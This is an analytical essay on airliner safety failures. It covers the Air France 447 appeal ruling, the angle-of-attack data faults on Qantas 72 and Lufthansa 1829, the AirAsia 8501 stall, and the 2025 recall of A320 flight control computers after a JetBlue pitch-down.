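The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists the faults it found. Four are Airbus's:

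- It did not provide a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure, although incidents involving all three probes had given it reason to.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It underestimated the fault by keeping it in the major class.
- It was slow to inform the airlines, which delayed decisions about training.

Air France's two faults were inadequate training and a failure to learn from its crews' reports in 2008 and 2009.

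The appeals court found that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. The judges therefore had to be certain that the companies' failings had helped put the crew in a situation they could not handle, but not that any single measure would have saved the aircraft. They also rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causes. According to AFP, presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

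Madec called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the companies could have avoided it if each had fully grasped how serious the failure was. The record partly supports this. The fault was well known, its frequency had jumped, captains had warned about its effects, and Airbus had described the risk of a stall in its 2008 presentation. An accident of this general kind was foreseeable, but it was much less foreseeable that a crew would keep pulling the nose up through 54 seconds of stall warning.

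The court's finding on training is the strongest, because it concerns the premise on which the whole safety argument relied. A message explaining the cause might have helped less than the court supposed, since the pilot not flying recognised within eleven seconds that the airspeed readings were lost. The court also relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. But the crew never said that the aircraft had stalled, and a recovery procedure helps only a crew that knows this.

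The court held that by keeping the fault's severity rating at "major", Airbus had deprived EASA of the chance to order changes in procedures and training, and had prevented the grounding of the aircraft. This is convincing for the years before September 2008, when the rating kept reports from reaching EASA. It is less convincing for the months that followed, because EASA, which was not on trial, then knew about the 17 cases, could have issued a directive at any time, and agreed with the rating.

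Both companies announced that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal and civil cases, which reviews questions of law without rehearing the evidence. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecution's position at the first trial and the acquittal. The convictions are not final while the appeals are pending. The families' lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, said there could be a third trial on the same evidence if the court finds fault with the judgment.

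## Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829: stall protection acting on false data

Air France 447 lost its stall protection, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, also Airbus flights, the protection was still active but received false angle-of-attack readings. It pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally, and for a time the pilots could not stop it by pulling back on the stick.

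### Two dives over the Indian Ocean

On 7 October 2008, almost eight months before the Air France accident, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. One of its three air data units began to send wrong values mixed with correct ones, and the autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Brief stall and overspeed warnings began to sound, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. The captain flew using the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were normal.

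Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4 degrees nose down and lost 690 feet before he could climb back. The load factor fell to −0.8 g near the middle of the cabin and probably beyond −1.2 g at the rear, so almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 400 feet in a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

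The ATSB counted at least 110 passengers and nine crew injured, out of 315 people on board. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened.

The pilots could have prevented the dives only by switching off the faulty unit's air data. But their fault screen showed a problem only with the unit's inertial part, which measures the aircraft's attitude and motion, and nothing suggested that the flight controls were at risk. ATSB investigators thought it unreasonable to expect this crew, or most others, to switch off the air data within the two minutes available.

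### How the computers filtered the angle of attack

For most measurements, the A330's flight control computers use the median of three values. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the nose, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the median wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side.

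An average is more vulnerable than a median to a single wild value. If the three readings are 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees, the median is still 2.3, but the average of the first two is about 26. Airbus added several safeguards. The computers limited how fast the value they used could change, and they compared each reading with the median of all three 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected the supplying unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

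These safeguards dealt with nearly every kind of error. If a sensor jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers rejected its unit before the 1.2 seconds were up. If a sensor produced one short spike, it was over by the time the computers returned to the current readings.

The gap came at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when the computers took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2 without limiting its rate of change or checking it against the third sensor. If a second spike was present then, they accepted it as a real measurement. The table shows the sequence that reproduced the first dive in Airbus's simulations.

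| Time since the first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Reading from unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| 0 seconds | First spike | about 2.3° | 2.3°, stored |
| Under 1 second | Normal again | about 2.3° | 2.3°, stored |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | about 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | about 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

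The limit on the rate of change was meant to keep errors out, but when the second spike ended, it let the false value fall only gradually. The nose-down command therefore lasted about 1.8 seconds.

Two functions acted on the false value. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees. Another function, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. The total of 10 degrees was close to the most the two could command together. While they were active, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

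The system detected that something was wrong only after the dive had begun. The command and checking channels of the flight control computer sampled the angle of attack at slightly different moments, so they calculated different elevator positions, and another computer took over. The second dive led to more such mismatches, and the aircraft reverted to alternate law and lost its stall protection. The other function remained available, but no third dive followed.

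### A correction that introduced the flaw

Airbus originally planned to use the A320's angle-of-attack filter on the A330 and A340. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct data from unit 1. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this and added the 1.2 seconds of stored data. Its engineers considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value, so they made the computers take a new one at the end. The redesign introduced a new fault about a year before the A340 was certified.

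In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen that a false high angle of attack could cause a pitch-down the crew could not counteract, and had rated this hazardous. But it had not foreseen the cause in this case. The only one it identified was two units sending wrong data at the same time, and it put the probability of that below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. They knew spikes occurred on many flights, but in their experience very few occurred on any one flight. The manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail. Tests would probably not have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone already suspected a problem.

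ATSB investigators think Airbus could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking every type of input in each mode of the filter, especially where the filter switched modes. This would have been a huge task for the whole flight control system, but it was more feasible for a small, late change to one algorithm. The certifying authority was unlikely to catch the flaw because it generally saw only the final design.

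By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 fleet had flown 28 million hours with no other known dive of this kind. That total includes more than a year of flying after the accident, so the fleet had flown somewhat less when the flaw appeared. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure. The ATSB therefore found that the aircraft had met the certification requirement even with the flaw.

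A single event is weak support for this. If the true rate had been exactly at the limit, the fleet would have had 2.8 such events on average, with a 23% chance of one or none. The estimated rate also depends on which aircraft are counted. At the end of 2008, only about 44% of these aircraft had the model of air data unit that failed on Qantas 72. If that share was typical of the whole period, the rate for aircraft with that model was about 8 × 10⁻⁸, just under the limit.

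The hazardous rating itself seems reasonable, because the filter's flaw could do much less harm near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the false value had lasted two seconds, and the other function worked only above Mach 0.65. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews of A330s fitted with this model of unit to switch off a unit's air data if its inertial part failed. It later removed the 1.2 seconds of stored data from the filter and made the computers reject a unit whose readings oscillated. Airbus also found limitations in the filters for several other measurements, but none was significant, and they mattered only if another unit was already out of use.

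### What nobody could explain about the air data unit

The spikes in the angle of attack were not random. An air data unit sends each measurement as a string of binary digits with a label that identifies it. The digit that stands for 32,768 feet in the code for altitude stands for 45 degrees in the code for angle of attack, and the other digits keep the same ratio. If the unit sent an altitude of 37,000 feet with the label for angle of attack, the receiving computers would therefore read

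37,000 × 45 / 32,768 ≈ 50.8 degrees

The flight recorder stored angle of attack in steps of about 0.35 degrees, so it would have recorded this as 50.625, exactly the value of the first spike. Some later angle-of-attack spikes did not match. The evidence is stronger for the Mach number, where 88% of the spikes matched the aircraft's altitude at the time. The investigators concluded that the unit's processor had probably been attaching the wrong labels to many of the values.

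The investigators never found out what had started the problem. They examined software errors, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including transmissions from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip in the unit. Such particles are always present at cruising altitude, but the investigators had too little evidence to show that one was responsible and no practical way to test the units for it.

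The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The manufacturer had built more than 8,000 units of this model, so a second failure in the same one suggests that it had a particular weakness. A third failure, in December 2008, involved a different unit on another Qantas A330, with processor components from the same or neighbouring production batches. These three were the only known cases in 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably acted on a slight hardware weakness that only a few units shared.

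The 2006 flight was a missed warning, though not an obvious one. False alerts continued for about half an hour until the crew switched off the unit's air data, but the aircraft never left its flight path. Mechanics tested the unit, found nothing wrong and left it in service. Restarting the unit always cleared the fault, and an aircraft with three units is designed to tolerate the loss of one. The ATSB thought there had been good reasons not to investigate further. In December 2008, a crew with Airbus's new instructions switched off the air data in only 28 seconds.

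### Two frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors gave wrong readings at once, a failure that Airbus had considered extremely improbable. Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 (a longer version of the A320), had taken off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. About eight minutes after departure, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later sensor 2 stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The third sensor was still working. The aircraft had just climbed out of the clouds at about 20,000 feet, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015).

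A vote among three sensors can fail if two of them are frozen. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are frozen at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, and the true angle of attack has fallen to 2.5. The median is 4.2, and the correct reading is the one furthest from it. If the gap grows large enough, the computers reject the third sensor and keep the two frozen ones, whose readings agree. Averaging sensors 1 and 2, as on the A330, would not have helped, because both were frozen.

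The false readings did no harm at first, because an angle of just over 4 degrees is safe at moderate speed. But the angle at which the stall protection acts decreases as the Mach number rises, as does the threshold for the stall warning. The Mach number rises during a climb even at a constant calibrated airspeed. At 280 knots, for example, it is about 0.61 at 20,000 feet and 0.76 at 31,000 feet. As Lufthansa 1829 climbed, the protection threshold fell below the frozen readings, although the true angle of attack was safe.

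The captain noticed growth in the band on the speed scale that shows the speeds at which the protection will act. The protection then took effect at about 31,000 feet and pushed the nose down.

When the sensors work, lowering the nose brings the measured angle of attack below the threshold, and the protection stops. Frozen readings cannot drop, so the nose-down command continues. If the aircraft also speeds up in the descent, the threshold falls further and the false readings exceed it by more. *OEB Alpha Prot*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes a warning to crews that describes this cycle.

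Pulling back on the stick may not stop the nose from dropping. Once an Airbus's stall protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack, up to a maximum when the pilot holds it fully back. If the frozen readings are above that maximum, the computers keep lowering the nose. EASA warned airlines that in the worst case the pitch-down "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs" (quoted in AirlineRatings, *Could this four page document have saved the lives of those on*, 2015).

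The captain had 12,414 hours on the type, and the first officer, who was flying, had 5,179. According to the interim report by the BFU, the German accident investigators (2015), the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, at roughly 27,000 feet. They ended the unwanted protection by switching off two of the three air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law. They then continued to Munich and landed safely.

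Switching off the units worked because the computers could no longer check the remaining one against another, so they disabled the stall protection.

EASA issued an emergency directive on the problem, 2014-0266-E, quoted in a post in another forum discussion, *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*. *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors In Pamplona Dive* (2015) reports that EASA and Airbus also gave crews instructions for dealing with the problem, and that the BFU wanted to find out how likely such events were.

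### How improbable were two wrong sensors?

Airbus had identified the danger of two wrong readings when it designed the A320's original filter, and considered it again for the A330 and A340. For the later aircraft, it calculated their probability using failure analyses from the air data units' manufacturers. Such figures may be accurate for faults inside the units, but water can freeze in two external sensors on the same flight, so those failures are not independent.

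In November 2008, six years before the Lufthansa 1829 incident, an A320 crashed off Perpignan in southern France during a check flight, killing all seven people aboard. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, which draws on the BEA's report, describes how angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving within about two minutes of each other and stayed at almost identical angles until the end of the flight. The effect was the opposite of that on Lufthansa 1829. The crew slowed the aircraft to test the stall protection, and the stuck sensors kept it from acting when the crew needed it.

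Lufthansa 1829 showed that two sensors freezing at the same angle could cause trouble on an ordinary climb, without any unusual action by the pilots. Perpignan had already made it unreasonable to treat such a failure as practically impossible, but many people might still have thought it endangered only crews who deliberately flew very slowly.

### Old faults and new combinations

An old, apparently harmless failure also became dangerous on a Boeing 777. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when the crew received a low-airspeed advisory, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007). The display then indicated both the overspeed limit and the stall limit. The nose pitched up, and the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and lost speed before the crew stabilised it, according to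 the US emergency directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*. An accelerometer in the air data unit had failed in June 2001, and the software had stopped using it. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* explains that when another accelerometer failed during the flight, the software began using the first one again. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* traces this to an error in the unit's original software that testing had not detected. The spare accelerometers had kept the unit working for four years, so nobody had been forced to repair it. The US regulator ordered airlines to replace the software.

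On all three flights, a weakness in the design had been there from the start, but it took further failures to expose it.

| Flight | Present in the original design | What else had to happen | Earlier sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | A filter that accepted an unchecked value after 1.2 seconds | Repeated spikes from one unit, with the right spacing | The same unit sent spikes in 2006 |
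| Lufthansa 1829 | A vote that two wrong sensors could win | Two sensors freezing at nearly the same angle, followed by a rise in Mach number | Two sensors froze together at Perpignan in 2008 |
| Malaysia Airlines 124 | Software that could use a failed accelerometer again | A second accelerometer failing years after the first | The first accelerometer failed in 2001 |

The software errors on Qantas 72 and Malaysia Airlines 124 were latent faults in the strict sense, because the software did something its designers had not intended. On Lufthansa 1829, the computers handled two matching readings as Airbus had designed them to. The mistake was in the estimate of how often two such readings would both be wrong.

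Some parts of these failures did not date from certification. The hardware weakness suspected in the Qantas unit probably affected only some production batches, so certification tests on other units could have missed it. The water or ice in the Lufthansa sensors was new on that flight. The combination of failures on the Lufthansa flight had a recent precedent at Perpignan, but there is no known case before Qantas 72 of spikes from an air data unit causing a dive.

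## AirAsia 8501 and the changes made after Air France 447

Air France 447 showed the industry that a crew could stall a sound airliner within a minute of losing the autopilot in cruise. Regulators, Airbus and the airlines changed equipment, procedures and training, but many changes were voluntary or took years. On 28 December 2014, five and a half years after the accident, an A320 flown by Indonesia AirAsia crashed into the sea on its way from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people aboard. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the aircraft had dropped out of normal law in cruise, the copilot had pulled it up into a stall, and the weather had played no part.

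### What changed after 2009

The table lists the main changes that bear on the Air France accident, with their legal force.

| Date | Change | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Air France finished replacing its older Thales probes with the newer Thales model | The airline's own decision |
| Summer 2009 | Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall | The airline's own decision |
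| 2009 | EASA banned the older Thales probe from A330s and A340s and allowed only one of the newer model per aircraft | Airworthiness directive, compulsory |
| September 2009 | Airbus asked airlines to practise manual flying and the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude | Recommendation |
| October 2009 | EASA adopted a tougher test for pitot probes | Standard for approving probes |
| December 2010 | EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds | Airworthiness directive, compulsory |
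| By 2011 | Manufacturers and the FAA, the American regulator, agreed on a stall procedure that puts lowering the nose first | Guidance |
| March 2011 | EASA proposed certification rules for ice crystals and applied similar conditions to new aircraft types in the meantime | Compulsory for new types |

Regulators required changes to probes and the autopilot, but the changes to training were voluntary. The ice-crystal rules they adopted in 2014 and 2015 applied to new designs, so aircraft already in service depended on the probe directive.

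That directive allowed only one of an aircraft's three probes to be a Thales model. Air France fitted Goodrich probes in two positions in August 2009 and in the third by February 2010. The airline therefore went back to three identical probes and gave up the protection of a mixed set, though this may have been worthwhile if the Goodrich model worked better in ice.

Pilots had previously learned to "power out" of an approaching stall while losing as little height as possible. This may fail at high altitude, and on aircraft with engines under the wings, extra thrust also pushes the nose up. Under the new stall procedure, pilots disconnect the autopilot and autothrust, lower the nose until every sign of the stall has gone, level the wings, and only then adjust the thrust.

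EASA did not change the severity rating behind the earlier decisions. After the accident, its test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating, BEA reports. But test pilots who know which fault is coming cannot show how a surprised airline crew will respond. BEA considered the rating's assumptions about crew behaviour unproven and wanted more evidence from airline service before the rating was confirmed.

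BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. For the cockpit, it asked EASA to look at a dedicated alert for inconsistent speeds, a visual stall warning, a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds, and ways to stop flight directors from reappearing by themselves or contradicting the stall warning. It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. For training, it recommended compulsory exercises in high-altitude stall recovery and scenarios that surprise the crew.

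Little of this had become law by the time of the AirAsia crash. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2014* (2015) describes design improvements to flight directors and stall warnings as still under way, and training for unexpected conditions as still under review. EASA had issued a bulletin on stall training in 2013, but it was only guidance.

EASA can close a recommendation without making the change the investigators wanted. Of the 133 recommendations from all accidents that it closed in 2014, it followed 35, responded to 66 with a different measure, and rejected 30. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2013* (2014) reports that since 2011 the agency had been closing recommendations as soon as it published the terms of reference for a new rule, which could be years before the rule itself. A year later it was keeping them open until the rulemaking was complete.

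The AirAsia aircraft, which Airbus built in 2008, lacked at least two features that BEA had proposed. Its cockpit did not display the angle of attack, and its flight recorder did not store what the copilot's main display showed. KNKT had to assume that the copilot's display matched the captain's. The French investigators also had to reconstruct the right-hand display on the Air France aircraft.

### A nuisance fault in the rudder limiter

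At high speed, a large rudder movement could overload the tail, so the A320 has a unit that limits how far the rudder can travel. Two flight augmentation computers control this unit, each through its own channel. On the accident aircraft, solder joints had cracked on the circuit boards of both channels, making the electrical contact intermittent.

KNKT attributes the cracks to fatigue, as the boards warmed and cooled each time the power came on or the aircraft climbed and descended. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that investigators also noted the boards' location in the tail, which has no air conditioning. Having two channels gave little protection against such cracks, because both went through the same temperature cycles.

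Airbus had known about the weakness for two decades. In 1993 it opened a file on cracked solder in the unit, which it closed in 1996 after introducing a new electronic module. In 2000 it opened another file on the same problem, which led to a better manufacturing process for the boards from 2002. The accident aircraft had both improvements, but its solder still cracked.

The fault was minor in itself. If both channels fail, the limiter stays in its last position, and the rudder, autopilot and autothrust keep working. The pilots get a chime, a caution light and an instruction to switch the two computers off and on again, one at a time, with push-buttons on the overhead panel.

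AirAsia's maintenance records for the aircraft list 23 such faults in 2014: seven from January to September, two in October, five in November and nine in December. The true number was higher. On 19 December, the fault occurred 22 times on two flights, and the crews cleared it each time, but the defect reporting system logged only one event.

Mechanics usually responded by resetting the computers and running a test, which the system passed. Airbus's troubleshooting manual called for a new electronic module if the problem persisted, but the mechanics treated each successful test as a repair and each recurrence as a new problem. Under the airline's rules, a defect counted as repetitive only if three attempts to fix it had failed within a short period, and the records showed no failed attempts. An intermittent fault can easily disappear before a mechanic looks for it, and the air data unit on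 the Qantas aircraft had also passed its tests in 2006.

On 25 December, the captain who later commanded the accident flight was about to leave Surabaya in the same aircraft when the fault appeared. He watched an engineer clear it by pulling and resetting the computers' circuit breakers, which cut their power completely. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the fault came back. The engineer told him he could do a reset whenever the instruction appeared on the cockpit screen, but the displayed procedure uses only the push-buttons. When the fault returned, mechanics replaced one of the computers. A workshop later found nothing wrong with the one they had removed.

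### From a reset to a 54-degree bank

Three days later, the A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet. The copilot, who was the pilot flying, had 2,247 flying hours, 1,367 of them on the type. The captain had 20,537 hours and had been an air force pilot and flying instructor. The limiter failed at 23:01, 23:09 and 23:13 UTC, and each time the crew cleared the fault with the push-buttons. It failed again at 23:15:36.

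This time the first computer lost power after 54 seconds, and the second lost it about 17 seconds later. The flight data show the same pattern as when the engineer pulled the breakers on the ground. A breaker can trip by itself, but someone has to push it back in. Power returned to both computers within seconds, so KNKT concludes that someone in the cockpit probably reset the breakers. The voice recording does not reveal who did it, because the conversation beforehand is unintelligible. The second computer's breakers are behind the copilot's seat, and a pilot has to leave his seat to reach them.

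Airbus had not clearly forbidden this. Its handbook limited resets in flight to a list of computers that did not include these two. But Airbus also told crews to "fully understand the consequences" before acting on any other computer, which a pilot could read as permission. The captain had seen the reset work on a parked aircraft and may have thought he understood it. Airbus also warned in the handbook against resetting more than one computer at a time without instructions.

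In flight, the consequences were very different. Each computer has an alternating-current and a direct-current supply. If the direct current is lost first, the computer shuts down at once and the rudder stays still. If the alternating current is lost first, the computer can move the rudder by about 2 degrees before it stops. While one computer was still working, the autopilot corrected a small rudder movement with the ailerons. When both computers had stopped, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the aircraft changed to alternate law, and the rudder stayed 2 degrees to the left. Restoring the power reversed none of this because nobody pressed the push-buttons that would have brought the computers back into use.

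The aircraft began to roll left at 6 degrees per second. Neither pilot touched his stick for nine seconds, by which time the bank had reached 54 degrees. People can normally feel a roll that fast, so the copilot may have sensed it while looking at something else. KNKT could not determine what he was paying attention to.

### "Pull down"

The copilot then pulled his stick back and to the right, and the bank fell from 54 to 9 degrees in about two seconds. He then pushed the stick fully left, and the aircraft rolled back to 53 degrees. KNKT suggests that the fast correction made him feel he was rolling too far to the right. The nose had meanwhile risen to 9 degrees, far more than he needed to regain his altitude, and the stall warning sounded for a second. He eased the stick forward, the warning stopped, and he pulled back again.

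The captain called "level" several times, which could have referred to the wings or the nose. At 23:17:15, with the nose 24 degrees up, he began to say "pull down". Pulling the stick raises the nose and pushing it lowers the nose, so the order was contradictory. The copilot mostly responded to these calls by pulling harder. The aircraft was already climbing steeply when the captain first said "pull down", so the order cannot have started the climb, but it may have prolonged it.

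The captain had no standard phrase to use. The airline's procedures included a call of "pitch" for an excessive nose angle, but only for approaches and go-arounds.

The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute, and its nose reached about 45 degrees above the horizon. The stall warning began again at 23:17:17 and sounded until the recording ended more than three minutes later, with a break of only one second. At the top of the climb, around 38,500 feet, the standby airspeed had fallen to 55 knots and the aircraft had rolled 104 degrees to the left.

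From 23:17:29 both pilots were using their sticks, and the flight control computers added the two inputs together. At about 28,000 feet, the captain was pushing his stick 15 degrees forward while the copilot held his 16 degrees back, so the combined command to the elevators was almost zero. A synthetic voice normally calls "dual input" when this happens, but the stall warning had priority and silenced it. The captain never said "I have control". He pressed the button that gives one stick priority, once for two seconds and once for five, but a pilot has to hold it for 40 seconds to lock out the other stick permanently.

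The crew got the wings and nose roughly level as the aircraft fell through 29,000 feet. But it was still stalled, because it was descending so steeply that its angle of attack stayed at about 40 degrees.

The pilots had practised stalls with the nose high, in exercises that ended before the wing had fully stalled. On Flight 8501, the aircraft looked level and had cruise power, yet it was losing about 12,000 feet per minute. The captain asked to switch his display to another air data source, perhaps because he thought the low speeds were false. KNKT considers that the pilots may not have recognised the stall.

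### The two accidents compared

| | Air France 447 | AirAsia 8501 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ice in the speed probes | Loss of power to two computers, probably after a reset by the crew |
| Airspeed readings at the start | False | Correct |
| First roll | 8 degrees in two seconds | 54 degrees in nine seconds |
| First pitch input | Nose up | Nose up |
| Highest rate of climb | 7,000 feet per minute | 11,000 feet per minute |
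| Stall warning | Continuous for 54 seconds, then on and off | Almost continuous for over three minutes |
| Change of control | Brief, and reversed without a word | None announced |
| From autopilot disconnection to the end | 4 minutes 23 seconds | 3 minutes 51 seconds |

Several things that may have misled the Air France pilots were absent on the AirAsia flight. The airspeed was correct when the autopilot disconnected, and the flight director still gave sound guidance. The stall warning did not behave as it had on Air France 447, where it stopped when the copilot pulled back and restarted when he pushed forward. A pilot can therefore hold an airliner in a stall even without false airspeeds or a reversed warning, though both may have contributed to the 2009 crash.

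The AirAsia aircraft banked far more steeply than Air France 447, its rudder kept rolling it to the left, and the captain's orders made matters worse. The crew's emergency also came from trying to stop a nuisance alarm, whereas the Air France crew had done nothing to cause theirs.

The handover from autopilot to crew was similar on both flights. During a quiet cruise, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled unexpectedly and the flight controls switched to a law with fewer protections. The pilot flying overcorrected in roll and pulled the nose up, and his colleague failed to take over effectively. Research cited by KNKT suggests that a startle reflex disrupts a skilled task for only five to ten seconds, so fear and confusion seem a better explanation for holding the stick back for minutes.

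The probe directive could not have prevented the AirAsia accident. It probably made ice blockage of the probes rarer, but other faults could still leave an unprepared crew flying by hand at high altitude. The industry had therefore not removed the broader failure mode of 2009, in which a crew stalls the aircraft after suddenly having to take control.

### How far this tests the reforms

The new stall procedure was in force at AirAsia, and the pilots' handbook told them to push the stick forward at the first sign of a stall. Both had trained in stall recovery, but the exercises stopped short of a stall. The copilot moved the stick forward after the first warning and eased his pull for a few seconds after the second, then went back to pulling. The change of procedure was right, but this crew needed more than the new procedure and the training they had received.

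By contrast, the A320 crews had received no upset training. Airbus still wrote in its training manual that fly-by-wire made upset recovery exercises unnecessary on its protected aircraft, the same reasoning it had applied to the A330 before 2009. Indonesia AirAsia had an upset course in its approved manual, with classroom and simulator sessions, but did not give it to A320 pilots because neither Airbus nor the Indonesian regulator required it. The regulator missed this omission in its audits. The crash therefore provides little evidence about whether upset training works. It is better evidence of how slowly voluntary training spreads, even after an accident as famous as Air France 447.

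The captain is a partial exception. He had done upset training on a Boeing 737 simulator, and his A320 course had included stall recovery in alternate law and a demonstration at high altitude. He seems to have understood that the nose was too high, and his first sustained inputs were nose-down. He may have retained the training, though he was also far more experienced than his colleague. But he did not take control from the pilot who was stalling the aircraft. The French investigators recommended in 2015 that pilots of aircraft with unconnected sticks train specifically in taking over control, and KNKT supported this.

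It is harder to know whether upset training prepares pilots for a real surprise. The Boeing 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues cannot settle this, because its pilots had reason to expect failures. BEA found that airline exercises were repetitive and that crews knew them in advance. A pilot who knows that a session is about stalls does not have to work out that the aircraft has stalled, which is the step both crews apparently missed. Simulators also may not reproduce an aircraft's behaviour accurately once the wing has stalled, so a pilot could learn the wrong response.

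A convincing test would give trained and untrained crews an unannounced failure during a seemingly routine session, some months after the course, and compare how many recover. Good results in rehearsed exercises show that pilots can perform the manoeuvre, but they are weaker evidence that a crew will recognise when to use it.

After the crash, Indonesia AirAsia added upset and stall recovery, high-altitude flying and manual handling to its training plans. KNKT asked the FAA and EASA to make upset recovery training compulsory sooner than 2019, a decade after Air France 447.

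## The 2025 recall of A320 flight control computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise without any command from its pilots, 37 years after the type entered service. Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to change the flight control software or computers on about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. It had concluded that radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running the latest software, and that the error could affect the elevators.

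### The pitch-down

JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation, and NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the agency's preliminary account.

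A drop of 100 feet can injure people if it starts abruptly. Anyone not strapped in leaves the seat when the aircraft accelerates downwards faster than gravity, and this can happen with little loss of height, since even a body in free fall drops only 16 feet in the first second. *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes a service cart pinning a flight attendant to the ceiling. *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (AirlineGeeks, 2025) reports that the crew then began a precautionary descent, so the much larger loss of altitude that followed was deliberate.

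Investigators ruled out several causes. Wise reports that the flight recorder showed the elevators moving in step with the forces in the cabin, so moving air had not pushed the aircraft down. The autopilot stayed on throughout, so neither pilot was flying by hand. Specialists found no defect in the sensors. On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, by contrast, the flight control computers had responded to false data they received.

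Suspicion fell on the two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. One controls the elevators and ailerons while the other monitors it and can take over. JetBlue told the FAA that ELAC 2 was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

The published accounts differ on when the aircraft pitched down. The BEA thinks it probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other, whereas Wise describes a dive that ended when the second computer took over. A fault in the switchover would be a different weakness from a fault in one computer's calculations. The recorder data might settle this, but the preliminary account doesn't include them.

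### Grounding 6,000 aircraft

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), attributed the weakness to the ELAC B hardware model running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

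EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA required airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, keeps this requirement but also allows later ELAC versions without the weakness.

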